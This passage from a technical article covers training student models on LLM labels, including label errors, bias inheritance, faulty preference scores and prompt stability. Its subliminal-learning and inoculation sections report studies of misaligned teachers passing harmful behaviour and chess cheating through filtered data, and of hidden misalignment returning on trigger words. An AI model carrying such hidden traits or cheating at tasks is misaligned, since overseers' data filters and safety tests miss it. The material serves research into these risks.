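This matters for anyone who uses the student to count the texts in a category. On average, about 16 percent of the texts in these tasks belonged to the target category. If the median figures applied to a task with 160 such texts in 1,000, the student trained on human labels would flag about 120 texts, which is 25 percent too few, and the student trained on GPT-4 labels would flag about 240, which is 50 percent too many.

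Pangakis and Wolken also found that many of GPT-4's false positives were texts containing language broadly associated with a category. In one task, GPT-4 first labeled American political speeches as being about immigration whenever they mentioned a foreign country or foreign national. The researchers corrected this by changing the prompt. Otherwise, a student model could easily have learned to treat a country's name as a sign of immigration, just as the news site's student model would learn to treat the reclaimed word as a sign of abuse.

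These results are compatible with Lu and Smith's. GPT-4 was a far stronger annotator than the small Qwen models, the researchers had checked its prompts against human labels, and each task was a single yes-or-no question. Lu and Smith's students also came close to the gold standard on film reviews. In both studies, the student's quality depended on the annotator's, and a student could score well overall while still making the annotator's characteristic mistakes.

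### When a student beats its annotator

Models trained on GPT-4's labels roughly matched GPT-4, but a trained model can also outperform its annotator. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025) trained RoBERTa to detect lexical bias, meaning slanted word choice, in news sentences. Three open-weight models labeled the sentences, and each sentence received the majority label. The prompts contained up to eight human-labeled examples with explanations by GPT-4. The finished dataset had 48,330 sentences.

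The student scored 5 to 9 percent higher than each of the three annotators on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On two test sets labeled by people, it did about as well as, or better than, a student trained on human labels.

Several things probably contributed to this. The student learned from the majority vote, which should be more accurate than any one annotator. If three annotators are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time:

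0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

A fair test of what the training added would compare the student with the annotators' vote. The annotators were also fairly weak. In a preliminary test with the same kind of prompt, they scored between 0.61 and 0.63 on the Matthews coefficient, while GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers excluded because of its cost, scored 0.75. The examples in the prompts came from BABE, one of the two datasets used for testing, so the annotators had some guidance on how BABE's human annotators applied the concept.

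The student found more of the biased sentences than the one trained on human labels but had lower precision, as the students of GPT-4 did. It was also less robust in stress tests, which change the input in ways that should not affect the label or check whether the model relies on misleading cues. A score on ordinary test sentences may not reveal this weakness, because the misleading cues in those sentences often coincide with real bias.

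The student may have learned these cues from the three annotators' labels, but the comparison can't prove it, because the two students were trained on different sentences as well as different labels. Horych and colleagues had also balanced their dataset so that half of its sentences were biased, compared with only about 10 percent in an earlier sample of news articles. A student trained on that mix may well label too many unbiased sentences as biased, even if every label in its training data was correct.

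#### Correcting noisy human labels

Another way to improve a student is to combine labels that have different errors. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, the human labels were noisy. People had read a news story about someone's misfortune, written an essay in response, and rated their own empathy from 1 to 7. The researchers suspected that many had filled in the questionnaire carelessly, so they had LLMs rate the essays with zero-shot prompts based on the same questionnaire. They replaced a person's score with the LLM's when the two differed by more than a set threshold.

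RoBERTa trained on the corrected scores reached a correlation of 0.648 with the human scores in the test set, a record for this dataset. Adding more essays with LLM scores also helped. The researchers left the test scores uncorrected, so the correlation does not simply reflect a match with the LLM's own scoring. It would be weaker evidence if the LLM had relabeled both sets.

Errors are harder to define here than in the abuse example. A person may feel sympathy without writing about it, so the questionnaire score can be correct even when the essay shows no sympathy. Replacing the score could still help a student model that sees only essays, because it cannot predict feelings that the essays don't express.

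#### The conditions for an improvement

A student can therefore exceed its annotator when the annotator's errors are mostly random, because the student averages them out. It can also do so when the labels combine several sources whose errors differ, or when its earlier training or some gold labels supply information that the annotator's labels lack.

A student may also fail to learn a systematic error because the error is too rare or too complicated. If only four of the 10,000 comments contained the reclaimed word, the student might ignore the pattern and judge those comments by the rest of their wording. That would be an improvement, but the student would probably also miss some equally rare kinds of abuse that the annotator labeled correctly.

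None of this helps with an error that all the sources share, such as the over-flagging of abuse that Kath and colleagues report for some chatbots trained on human feedback.

### Social bias in generated training texts

Developers also train models on texts that a chatbot has written, and bias in those texts can change how the trained model treats groups of people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this for gender and culture on ten tasks in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They call the spread and growth of bias when models train on LLM-generated data "bias inheritance."

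The main model, the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, wrote short professional biographies and answered opinion questions as members of different cultures. The researchers designed prompts to produce six kinds of biased text, for example by comparing groups directly or by using names that suggest a gender. They then trained the same Llama model on mixtures of real and generated text, in which the generated share was 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent.

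Unlike in the news site's project, the model trained on its own output rather than another model's, and the researchers deliberately asked for biased texts. Their results show how biased data can affect a model, but they don't measure how much bias an ordinary annotation prompt introduces.

On the gender tasks, the effects mostly favored men. After training, the model became better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's. It recommended higher salaries for both, but the increase was larger for men. The researchers attribute this to the dominance of men in the model's original training text, which may be right. A shortage of women in the generated data can't be the cause, because Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for most of the professions when the prompts did not mention gender.

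Among the cultural tasks, the model got worse at those closely related to bias, such as detecting misogyny, even with a small share of generated data. On less closely related tasks, a share of 10 or 20 percent generally improved its scores, so a developer who checked only those tasks would conclude that the data had helped.

The bias also grew when the researchers repeated the process. In each round, they mixed new real biographies with an equal number of generated ones, this time from prompts that did not ask for bias. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women from round to round. Accuracy at identifying professions eventually fell for everyone. This problem might affect a developer who uses each student to label data for the next, but not one who trains a single student once.

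The effect reversed in GPT-4o mini, a closed model. After the researchers replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with biased ones, the trained model recommended lower salaries for men and higher salaries for women. They suggest that its earlier training for fairness had made it sensitive to gender, so it overcorrected when trained on biased texts. Whatever the cause, a developer can't predict the direction of the trained model's bias from the training texts alone. None of the three remedies that Li, Chen and colleagues tried worked in every case.

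### Wrong ratings in preference data

Errors can reach a chatbot through ratings as well as labels. *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced one of the most widely used open collections of such ratings. The collection has about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various models. GPT-4 rated every answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. It also separately wrote a critique of each answer and gave an overall score.

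Most developers use a version that reduces the four answers to a pair. As *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes, the answer with the highest score becomes "chosen", and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes "rejected". Researchers trained the open chatbot Zephyr-7B-beta on these pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, DPO minimizes

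loss = −log σ(β × [r(chosen) − r(rejected)]),

where r(answer) is the logarithm of the student's probability for the answer divided by the starting model's probability. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Training therefore raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that this is a form of distillation, because the answers and ratings come from LLMs and not from people.

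The loss uses only the order of GPT-4's scores, so a pair with scores of 10 and 9 has the same weight as a pair with scores of 10 and 2. If GPT-4 gets the order wrong, the pair trains the student toward the worse response.

#### Scores of 10 for bad answers

In December 2023, Argilla, a company that makes annotation software, reported a serious fault in the overall scores. Its staff had sorted the chosen answers by score and found that many of the best-rated ones they read were bad. GPT-4's written critiques of these answers were very negative, but the scores beside them were usually 10, the highest possible. The staff found hundreds of such cases and later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000.

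GPT-4 apparently judged these answers correctly, since the critiques described them accurately, but the recorded scores were wrong. Argilla does not name a cause, though misreading a score of 1 as 10 would produce this pattern.

About 2,000 of the roughly 256,000 answers, less than 1 percent, have faulty scores. Converting the scores to pairs makes these errors more harmful because it selects the answer with the highest score for each prompt, and an answer with a false 10 is almost always selected. If each faulty score belonged to a different prompt, about 3 percent of the pairs would train the student to prefer a bad answer. The errors are also systematic, since they affect the worst answers.

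Argilla built new pairs from the average of the four separate ratings and trained a chatbot called Notus on them. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the chosen answer changed in about half of the pairs. Most of those changes can't be due to the fault, which affected far fewer answers. They show how often two reasonable ways of combining GPT-4's judgments produce different winners.

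Notus and Zephyr had the same starting model and training method, so a comparison between them isolates the effect of the pairs. The difference was small. Notus won 91.4 percent of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of chatbot answers, and Zephyr won 90.6 percent. On another test, Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 and Notus scored 7.30. GPT-4 judged both tests and could easily miss faults that come from its own preferences. The results also do not show that the bad pairs were harmless, because Argilla changed the scoring method for every pair at once.

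Many pairs may have been too close in quality for their order to matter much. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes that GPT-4 often gave the chosen and rejected answers identical scores, and that its ratings agreed with human judgments only 59 to 68 percent of the time. When the researchers removed pairs whose order a separately trained rating model disputed, the resulting students did better on almost all benchmarks. This suggests that wrong or doubtful pairs affect students, even if the comparison between Notus and Zephyr hardly shows it.

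A pair also hides disagreements among the four ratings. *Helpful or Safe?* argues that when the more helpful answer is the less safe one, reducing the ratings to a single winner forces a choice between the two. The student then learns that choice with no indication that the ratings conflicted. The paired data remain in use. *MAPES* (2026) trained on them after removing pairs with missing ratings and pairs whose chosen answer had scored lower than the rejected one.

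#### A preference for longer answers

A rater's preference for length could reach the student in the same way. Suppose the rater picks the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time. Length then predicts the winner better than chance, so DPO pushes the student toward longer answers. More pairs from the same rater would make this pattern clearer, because the rater's errors tend to favor longer answers.

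The evidence that a student model learns its rater's preference for longer answers is indirect. LLM judges tend to rate longer texts higher, and the summarizers in Liu and colleagues' study wrote summaries of almost the same length as their annotators'. But those summarizers learned by imitating texts, not from ratings, and the comparison of Notus with Zephyr did not measure length. A developer can test for the effect by training one student on all the pairs and another only on pairs whose answers are about equally long. If the first student writes longer answers than the second and people do not find them better, it has probably learned the rater's preference.

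## Traits that pass to the student without showing in the labels

A careful reader with gold labels could find most of the errors described so far, because each appears as a wrong label, a wrong score or a distorted text. A student can also learn traits that no single training example reveals. Some come from the annotator's prompt, which the student never sees. Others, found in experiments since 2025, have no visible connection to the training data.

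### Instructions that become defaults

Suppose the news site permits insults against politicians and includes this rule in its annotation prompt. The training file contains only comments and labels, so the student learns to allow these insults, but nothing in the file shows that this was one site's policy. If the site later gives the filter to a publisher with stricter rules, the filter will still allow the insults, and editing a prompt won't change that. Similarly, a student trained on summaries written for doctors will write for doctors, whoever the reader is.

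Developers sometimes want this effect. Askell and colleagues introduced a method for it, context distillation, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their prompt consisted of fourteen conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They then trained the model to respond without the prompt as it had responded with it, by minimizing

loss = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X)),

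where C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p is the model in training. Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt would have a different effect. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt expects 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on that list does not. On many tests the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one, although contractors who chatted with both preferred the prompted one about 53 percent of the time.

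*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) measured how much of an instruction a student learns. One copy of an 11-billion-parameter model had a task description and four worked examples in its prompt. A second copy was trained to give the same answers from the input alone. Averaged over ten tasks, the second copy's ROUGE-L score rose from 9.0 to 34.7, closing about three quarters of the gap to the first copy's 43.4.

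They also trained a student to perform one of four tasks depending on a number in its prompt. When each number always came with the same kind of text during training, the student was 68 percent accurate with the right number and 61 percent accurate with a wrong one, so it had mostly learned to recognize the kind of text. When the texts were mixed, it was 70 percent accurate with the right number and 16 percent accurate with a wrong one. A student can therefore associate an instruction it has absorbed with whatever the training inputs have in common.

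A persona set by a prompt can also become a model's default. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) notes that Choi and colleagues distilled short persona prompts in 2022. In Snell and colleagues' experiments, the two models were copies of each other, but the news site's case doesn't depend on that, because any student capable of learning a rule can learn it from labels that follow it.

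### Style, refusals and the wrong name

Free text shows more of the annotator than a label does, and students copy the easy parts first. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT, but the students had gained little on tasks that the training answers didn't cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's style without its factual accuracy. Those models are now very old, and students can gain skill by training on the task itself, as Elaraby and colleagues' legal summarizers did.

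A student copies refusals just as easily. If the annotator declines to summarize some articles about violent crime and the developer keeps those replies, the student will learn to decline too. A student can also learn the wrong name for itself. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 model often called itself ChatGPT. That alone doesn't prove that DeepSeek deliberately trained on ChatGPT's answers, because the web contains many of them. A developer can find most refusals and self-descriptions by searching the training text for stock phrases and company names.

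### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found traits that such a search can't catch. Subliminal learning means that a student acquires a trait from data with no visible connection to it. Researchers call the model that produces the data the teacher, since it usually labels nothing. The main experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers gave a model a system prompt telling it to love owls. This was the teacher.
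2. The teacher wrote lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A filter discarded every reply that was not a list of numbers in a strict format.
4. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt. This was the student.
5. They asked the student about its favorite animal in many different ways.

They compared the student with the original model and with a second student trained on numbers from a teacher that had no owl prompt. The second comparison matters more because training on numbers could by itself change a model's answers about animals. The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student mentioned its teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the control. Computer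 code and step-by-step mathematical reasoning also transmitted traits.

In a more worrying version, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers to ordinary questions. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers. The same happened when they trained the student on the teacher's mathematical reasoning and kept only correct and harmless examples. Neither LLM classifiers nor the researchers, who read many examples themselves, reliably detected the traits in the data.

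#### The argument from shared weights

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher. A simplified version of the argument uses squared error as the loss. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the outputs for some input respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. To reduce that difference, training changes the student's weights in the direction s = JᵀJd. The overlap between the two changes is

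d · s = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whether the input is about owls or numbers. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the difference in their outputs no longer comes from d alone, and the argument fails.

The proof covers a single step and assumes that the trait came from a change in weights, but an owl prompt changes no weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains the prompted case. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's hidden states to push its answers in one direction. The prompt shifts the teacher's hidden states roughly as such a vector would, and the student learns a similar shift from the numbers the teacher writes. When the researchers removed this shift from the teacher while it wrote, the trait almost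 stopped passing to the student. Removing the learned shift from the student eliminated more than half of the trait's effect. Two unrelated models represent owls differently, which would explain why the shift doesn't pass between them.

### Does transfer need a shared base model?

Cloud and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 nano passed traits to another copy of itself trained on numbers it had generated, but not to Qwen2.5. Traits also passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved state of an earlier model. Two models with different product names may therefore have the same starting weights.

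*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) later extended the finding to more complicated traits. A teacher trained to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and any answers about letters or spelling were removed. A student with the same base model, trained on the remaining answers, improved at counting from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. A student with a different base model scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for its control, although direct training on the task raised that model to 80.9 percent. In another experiment, a teacher steered to cheat at a chess task generated numbers, and a student with the same model trained on them. The student cheated in 58.3 percent of games, up from 10.9 percent before training.

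Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) present the strongest challenge to the limit in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained many students with varied settings and counted how many favored the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The first three rows of the table are for Pythia, a family of small research models, and the last row pairs Pythia with OLMo.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
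|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14 | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models was far more common than expected by chance, so a shared base model is not strictly necessary. But it was much weaker than transfer between models that share a base, and the largest cross-model gains in Pythia often came after long training that damaged the student's language. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found only weak transfer between base models.

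Tang and colleagues saw no consistent advantage for same-model pairs when the student learned from the teacher's full next-word probabilities. However, these include probabilities for animal names, even if no animal appears in the text. With those excluded, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

Traits may pass between different base models more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Draganov and colleagues prompted a teacher model to favor, for example, the United Kingdom, and had it answer everyday instructions. Students with other base models picked up the preference even after an LLM judge had removed answers that visibly showed it. Feng and colleagues report that later studies found subtle traces in such data, and that people and LLM judges could often identify them. This kind of transfer may therefore be ordinary learning from hints that the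 filter missed.

### Three kinds of student

Hidden transfer is least likely when the student is a small classifier such as RoBERTa, because its starting weights and architecture differ from those of any current chatbot. It also outputs only labels, so it can't name a favorite animal. A hidden trait could matter only by changing which labels the classifier assigns, and the news site would see those changes as labeling errors.

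An open model trained on a closed chatbot's text usually has a different base model from the chatbot, so signals like those in number sequences should be weak. The larger risk is the prose, which can carry opinions and hints across models. The developer also can't always be sure that the base models differ, because a vendor that sells a closed model and releases an open-weight one might have started both from the same checkpoint.

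Subliminal learning is most likely when a developer fine-tunes a model through the annotator's own vendor. If the annotator and student are the same unmodified model, the student already has most of the annotator's traits. Any new traits would come from the annotation prompt, such as a persona, or from earlier fine-tuning of the annotator. A developer could reduce this risk by using a plain prompt and an annotator without custom training, if the vendor's terms permit training the student at all.

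The vendor's training method also affects how strongly a trait transfers, and developers often can't see which method was used. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher prompted to love cats. After full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, a student named the cat as its favorite animal 3 percent of the time. The figure was 87 percent with the smallest version of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses less computation because it trains only a small addition to the model. Adding more new examples also strengthened transfer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, but both Feng's and Tang's teams found it with full fine-tuning under some conditions. The LoRA Artifact paper also found that the effect weakened or vanished when the system prompt differed between training and testing, so a test for a hidden trait should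 include the system prompt from training.

### How much a single label can carry

A list of ten three-digit numbers can carry about 100 bits of information. A label of ABUSIVE or NOT_ABUSIVE carries at most one bit, and most of that should depend on the comment. One bit per example can still be enough to pass a trait to the student, at least in a setup designed to do so.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student wrote five number lists per prompt, and a copy of the same model with an animal-loving prompt judged them. The researchers calculated how much more probable each list became under the judge's animal prompt, then marked the list with the largest increase as chosen and the one with the smallest as rejected. They trained one student on these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs reversed. The first gave the judge's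 animal a higher probability than the second did on 82 percent of questions for cats, 96 percent for lions and 52 percent for pandas, where 50 would mean no difference.

An ordinary annotator answers a written question instead. When Magistrali and colleagues asked the same kind of judge to pick between two lists, the figures were 0, 12 and 34 percent, the reverse of what they expected. Judges they had fine-tuned to favor an animal gave mixed results. The trait did not pass reliably in these tests, which were preliminary but are the closest to real annotation.

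Scores can carry a trait too. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a student write lists of numbers or invented syllables and rewarded the lists that were most probable under a judge model that favored a particular animal. The judge was again a copy of the student's base model. The student's preference moved toward the judge's animal in 18 of 46 valid experiments. The shifts were small, and only two experiments showed signs of a change in which animal the student actually named. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges built on other models.

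The annotator's probabilities, such as 0.7 for ABUSIVE, give the student more information than the labels alone. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a small network to memorize points with random labels from three classes. One student learned from the network's probabilities for 60 percent of the points and then labeled about half of the remaining points correctly. Another learned from the labels alone and got about 30 percent right, which is roughly chance. Because the labels were random, the first student's advantage could only have come from what the network had memorized. Dubiński and colleagues saw a similar contrast with text, where a student acquired part of an arbitrary numerical skill from its teacher's probabilities but none of it from the words the teacher had chosen.

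No experiment described here trained a student on zero-shot category labels for real texts and then tested it for an unrelated trait. It is reasonable to expect little or no trait transfer from a closed chatbot's labels to RoBERTa, but this is only an inference from differences in models and methods.

#### Labels that the student would reject

Training on even plain answers can change a student's behavior beyond the task if the student is a large language model. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on harmless but false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The lower the probability the model gave the false answers before training, the more misaligned it became on unrelated questions. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned responses rose from 4 percent with mildly wrong answers to over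 60 percent with the most absurd ones. In a related test on false facts about current events, a safety classifier flagged at most 2.2 percent of any training set.

The researchers made these answers wrong on purpose, and a normal annotator's mistakes would be rarer and less absurd. But a consistent error, such as marking every reclaimed word as abuse, might conflict with what a capable student already represents as correct. No one has tested whether this changes the student's behavior outside the labeling task.

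### Inoculation prompting

Context distillation removes a prompt from the training data so that its effect becomes the default. Inoculation prompting instead adds a prompt that asks for an unwanted behavior, to keep that behavior from becoming the default. For example, the developer puts "You are a sycophantic assistant" above training answers that flatter the user. Training then ties the flattery to that instruction, which the developer leaves out when the student is in use.

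Two teams published inoculation prompting in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested models trained on insecure code, which can make a model broadly misaligned. Training prompts that mentioned "malice" prevented almost all of this misalignment, while prompts that mentioned being "evil" were somewhat less effective. The other paper, by Wichers and colleagues (2025), found that instructions that elicited a behavior more strongly before training usually suppressed it better afterward, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. However, three instructions that elicited a lot of flattery did little to suppress it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often fail to elicit the unwanted behavior at all, perhaps because the model refuses, and proposes replacing them with trained additions to the model.

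Inoculation hides a behavior more than it removes it. In the first team's tests, even the prompt "You write secure code" could bring the misalignment back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which used a "quarantine" marker in its training prompts, found that the word "quarantine" in a later prompt raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51, and the word "sandbox" raised it to 0.38. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the behavior returned most under prompts that put the model in a state similar to its state during training. A general safety test can miss this behavior. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a narrower use, in which examples without the unwanted behavior get neutral prompts or prompts that negate the inoculation instruction.

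Using the method for annotation also requires a developer who knows which trait to name and a student that can follow instructions, which rules out a classifier like RoBERTa. The method may be more useful for assumptions the developer already knows about. If the news site trains a language model as its filter, it could put the rule about politicians in the prompt for half of the comments and the stricter rule in the prompt for the other half, with each half labeled according to its rule. The rule would then stay in the prompt, where a second publisher could change it.

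## Measuring label quality and dependence on the prompt

The news site's annotator was 85 percent accurate on 200 gold-labeled comments. Another 200 comments would have given a somewhat different figure, and overall accuracy can hide systematic errors that the student model learns. The site needs a better gold sample. It also needs to know how much the labels depend on the wording of the prompt, which kinds of comments the annotator mislabels, and what the student has learned from the labels.

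### How many gold labels are enough

For a random sample of n texts, the 95 percent margin of error on a share p is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

If 90 percent of the labels in a sample of 400 comments are correct, the margin of error is 2.9 points. The accuracy on all 50,000 comments is then probably between 87 and 93 percent, which is precise enough for most purposes.

The margin on recall for a rare class is much wider, because only the texts in that class count. If 5 percent of the comments are abusive, a sample of 400 contains about 20 of them. A recall of 80 percent, or 16 out of 20, then has a margin of 17.5 points. The formula is crude for so few texts, and the more accurate Wilson interval runs from 58 to 92 percent.

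Samples this small are common. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle risky situations, a panel of five LLM judges agreed with the human verdict on 66 of 84 scenarios, or 78.6 percent (Wilson interval 68.7 to 86.0).

Solving the formula for n gives the sample size for a chosen margin. To measure a recall of about 80 percent to within 5 points, the news site needs 246 abusive comments, which means reading about 4,900 randomly chosen comments.

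The recommended sample size depends on the purpose. McLaren and colleagues consider a few hundred texts, spread across the categories, typically enough to compare models. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of English grammar, recommends a margin of error of one percentage point for the final check on a finished dataset. At an expected accuracy of 96 percent, that means checking about 1,430 of the site's 50,000 comments. Only about 72 of those would be abusive, so the margin of error on recall would still be about 9 points. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) states that there is no standard method for choosing the sample size and proposes a formula that directs human reviewers to the groups of items where they are most needed.

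### Stratified samples

Stratified sampling means dividing the texts into groups, called strata, and drawing a set number from each. The news site knows which comments the annotator flagged, though not which ones are abusive, so it can divide them into flagged and unflagged comments. Suppose it has people check 200 from each group.

| Annotator's label | Comments | Checked by people | Abusive among those checked |
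|---|---|---|---|
| ABUSIVE | 5,000 | 200 | 100 |
| NOT_ABUSIVE | 45,000 | 200 | 2 |

Each checked comment in the first row represents 25 comments, and each one in the second row represents 225. The annotator therefore found about 2,500 abusive comments and missed about 450, a recall of 85 percent. Without the weights, recall would be calculated as 100 ÷ 102, or 98 percent.

The sample measures precision well, but the weighted recall is still unreliable because it depends on only two missed comments. If people had found four, it would be 74 percent. The site should check more of the unflagged comments, especially those that a second model flags, to improve the recall estimate.

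A sample with extra texts from rare classes also can't give the overall accuracy unless the results are weighted. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), LLM labels for risk factors in chatbot conversations matched a human annotator's 92.4 percent of the time, ranging from 83.1 percent on the worst factor to 98.9 percent on the best. The researchers chose the conversations partly to include enough rare cases, and they note that the 92.4 percent figure does not describe the labels in general.

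Sometimes a class has too few texts for any design to help. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) aimed for about 100 test documents per class, but in one dataset the blame-shifting class provided only 21.

### Choosing a prompt and scoring it

Two prompts should be compared on the same gold comments, so that a difference in accuracy can't come from one set of comments being harder. Suppose the old prompt gets 350 of 400 comments right and the new one gets 364, a gain of 3.5 percentage points. If each prompt had been tested on a separate set of 400 comments, the margin of error on the difference would be more than 4 points, and the gain could easily be due to chance.

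When both prompts label the same comments, the comparison depends only on the comments that exactly one prompt labels correctly. Suppose the new prompt corrects 22 labels and gets 8 wrong that the old prompt had right. If the prompts were equally good, each of these 30 comments would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2 percent of the time. The margin of error on the gain falls to 2.7 points. The site should also read the 8 comments that the new prompt got wrong, because they may have something in common.

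The site then needs to score the winning prompt on a new sample, because some of the prompt's lead is usually luck that a new sample would not repeat. Suppose the site tries 20 prompts that all have a true accuracy of 90 percent and a true recall of 80 percent. If their errors were unrelated, the best accuracy on 400 comments would be about 93 percent, and the best recall on the 20 abusive ones would be about 95 percent. Prompts given to the same annotator share many errors, so the actual overestimate would be smaller.

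McLaren and colleagues therefore recommend three separate sets of human-labeled texts for researchers who revise their prompts: one to supply examples for the prompt, one to compare versions, and one to score the final version once. They add that a researcher who gives the model the human annotators' codebook unchanged doesn't need the extra test set. That is safe only if the researcher doesn't use the same texts to choose among several models, since the best model's score can also be partly due to chance.

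The sets must also be separate in content. For *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, researchers kept all conversations from a test case in the same set. The news site should do the same with comments that quote or copy one another. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, gold texts must also stay out of the training data, so the site has to remove them from the student's training file.

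### Agreement across prompts

A gold sample measures the labels from one prompt. To find out whether another reasonable wording would have produced the same labels, the developer can compare prompts with one another, which requires no gold labels. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, treat prompts as if they were human coders and measure two kinds of stability:

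1. **Across runs.** The annotator labels the same texts many times with one prompt, and each run counts as a coder.
2. **Across wordings.** A separate language model paraphrases the prompt, the annotator labels the same texts with each paraphrase, and each paraphrase counts as a coder.

Both scores are Krippendorff's alpha, calculated as it would be for human coders. The researchers used 30 runs for the first score. For the second, they generated ten paraphrases at each of 25 temperatures. Prompts generated at high temperatures may no longer describe the task, so only the close paraphrases generated at low temperatures test the effect of changes in wording alone.

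Barrie and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, which newer models have since replaced, on 12 tasks. Labels from repeated runs of the same prompt mostly agreed well. Rewording the prompt reduced agreement more, and on seven tasks the agreement score quickly fell below 0.8 or varied widely even at fairly low temperatures. These tasks included judging the tone of news articles, the stance of tweets about Donald Trump, and which issue a survey respondent considered most important.

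Some of the instability had simple causes. On the survey answers, stability rose sharply after the researchers removed replies in the wrong format, so the labels had been fairly stable. The news prompt had contradictory instructions, first limiting the answer to "positive or negative" and then allowing "neutral", which may have made those labels less stable. The hardest case was guessing someone's vote from a short profile that left out party and ideology. Neither removing replies in the wrong format nor switching to GPT-4o mini helped much, probably because the profiles contained too little information.

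The full set of tests cost about $158, but tests on 2 percent of the data showed the same basic trends for most tasks. The researchers recommend running the check before paying for gold labels, since a low score means the prompt, the categories or the model may need to change first.

A rough benchmark for alpha is 0.8, borrowed from studies of human coders. It is hard to reach for rare classes, where a few disagreements lower alpha sharply.

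#### Inter-prompt reliability

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* proposes a simpler measure, the share of texts that two prompts label the same way:

agreement(i, j) = number of texts with the same label under prompts i and j ÷ number of texts.

Inter-prompt reliability is the average of this share over all pairs of prompts, together with its standard deviation. The measure is easy to interpret but does not correct for chance, so two prompts that each flagged a random 5 percent of comments would agree on about 90 percent of all comments.

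The experiment used 20 prompts per task, ten formal and ten conversational, with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero. In the first task, the models sorted 500 questions by the type of answer required, such as a person or a number. Across prompts, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6 to 80.8 percent and Llama's from 39.2 to 75.6 percent. GPT-4o mini's worst and best prompts listed the same six categories without defining them, so vague instructions may account for much of the spread.

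The second task was to rate the truth of 1,200 political statements on a six-point scale. The paper concludes that the models were stable but wrong, which it calls "stubborn consistency". Only about 30 percent of the labels were exactly right, but the evidence for stability is weaker. With partial credit for nearby ratings, agreement varied by only about 3 points between pairs of prompts, but partial credit hides many changed labels. When only identical ratings counted, two prompts agreed on 46 to 71 percent of the statements. GPT-4o mini had averaged 71 percent on the question task, which was supposedly less stable.

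The paper infers stability from the low standard deviation, which shows only that most pairs of prompts agreed about equally often. It would be zero even if every pair agreed on exactly half of the texts.

#### What stability can reveal about accuracy

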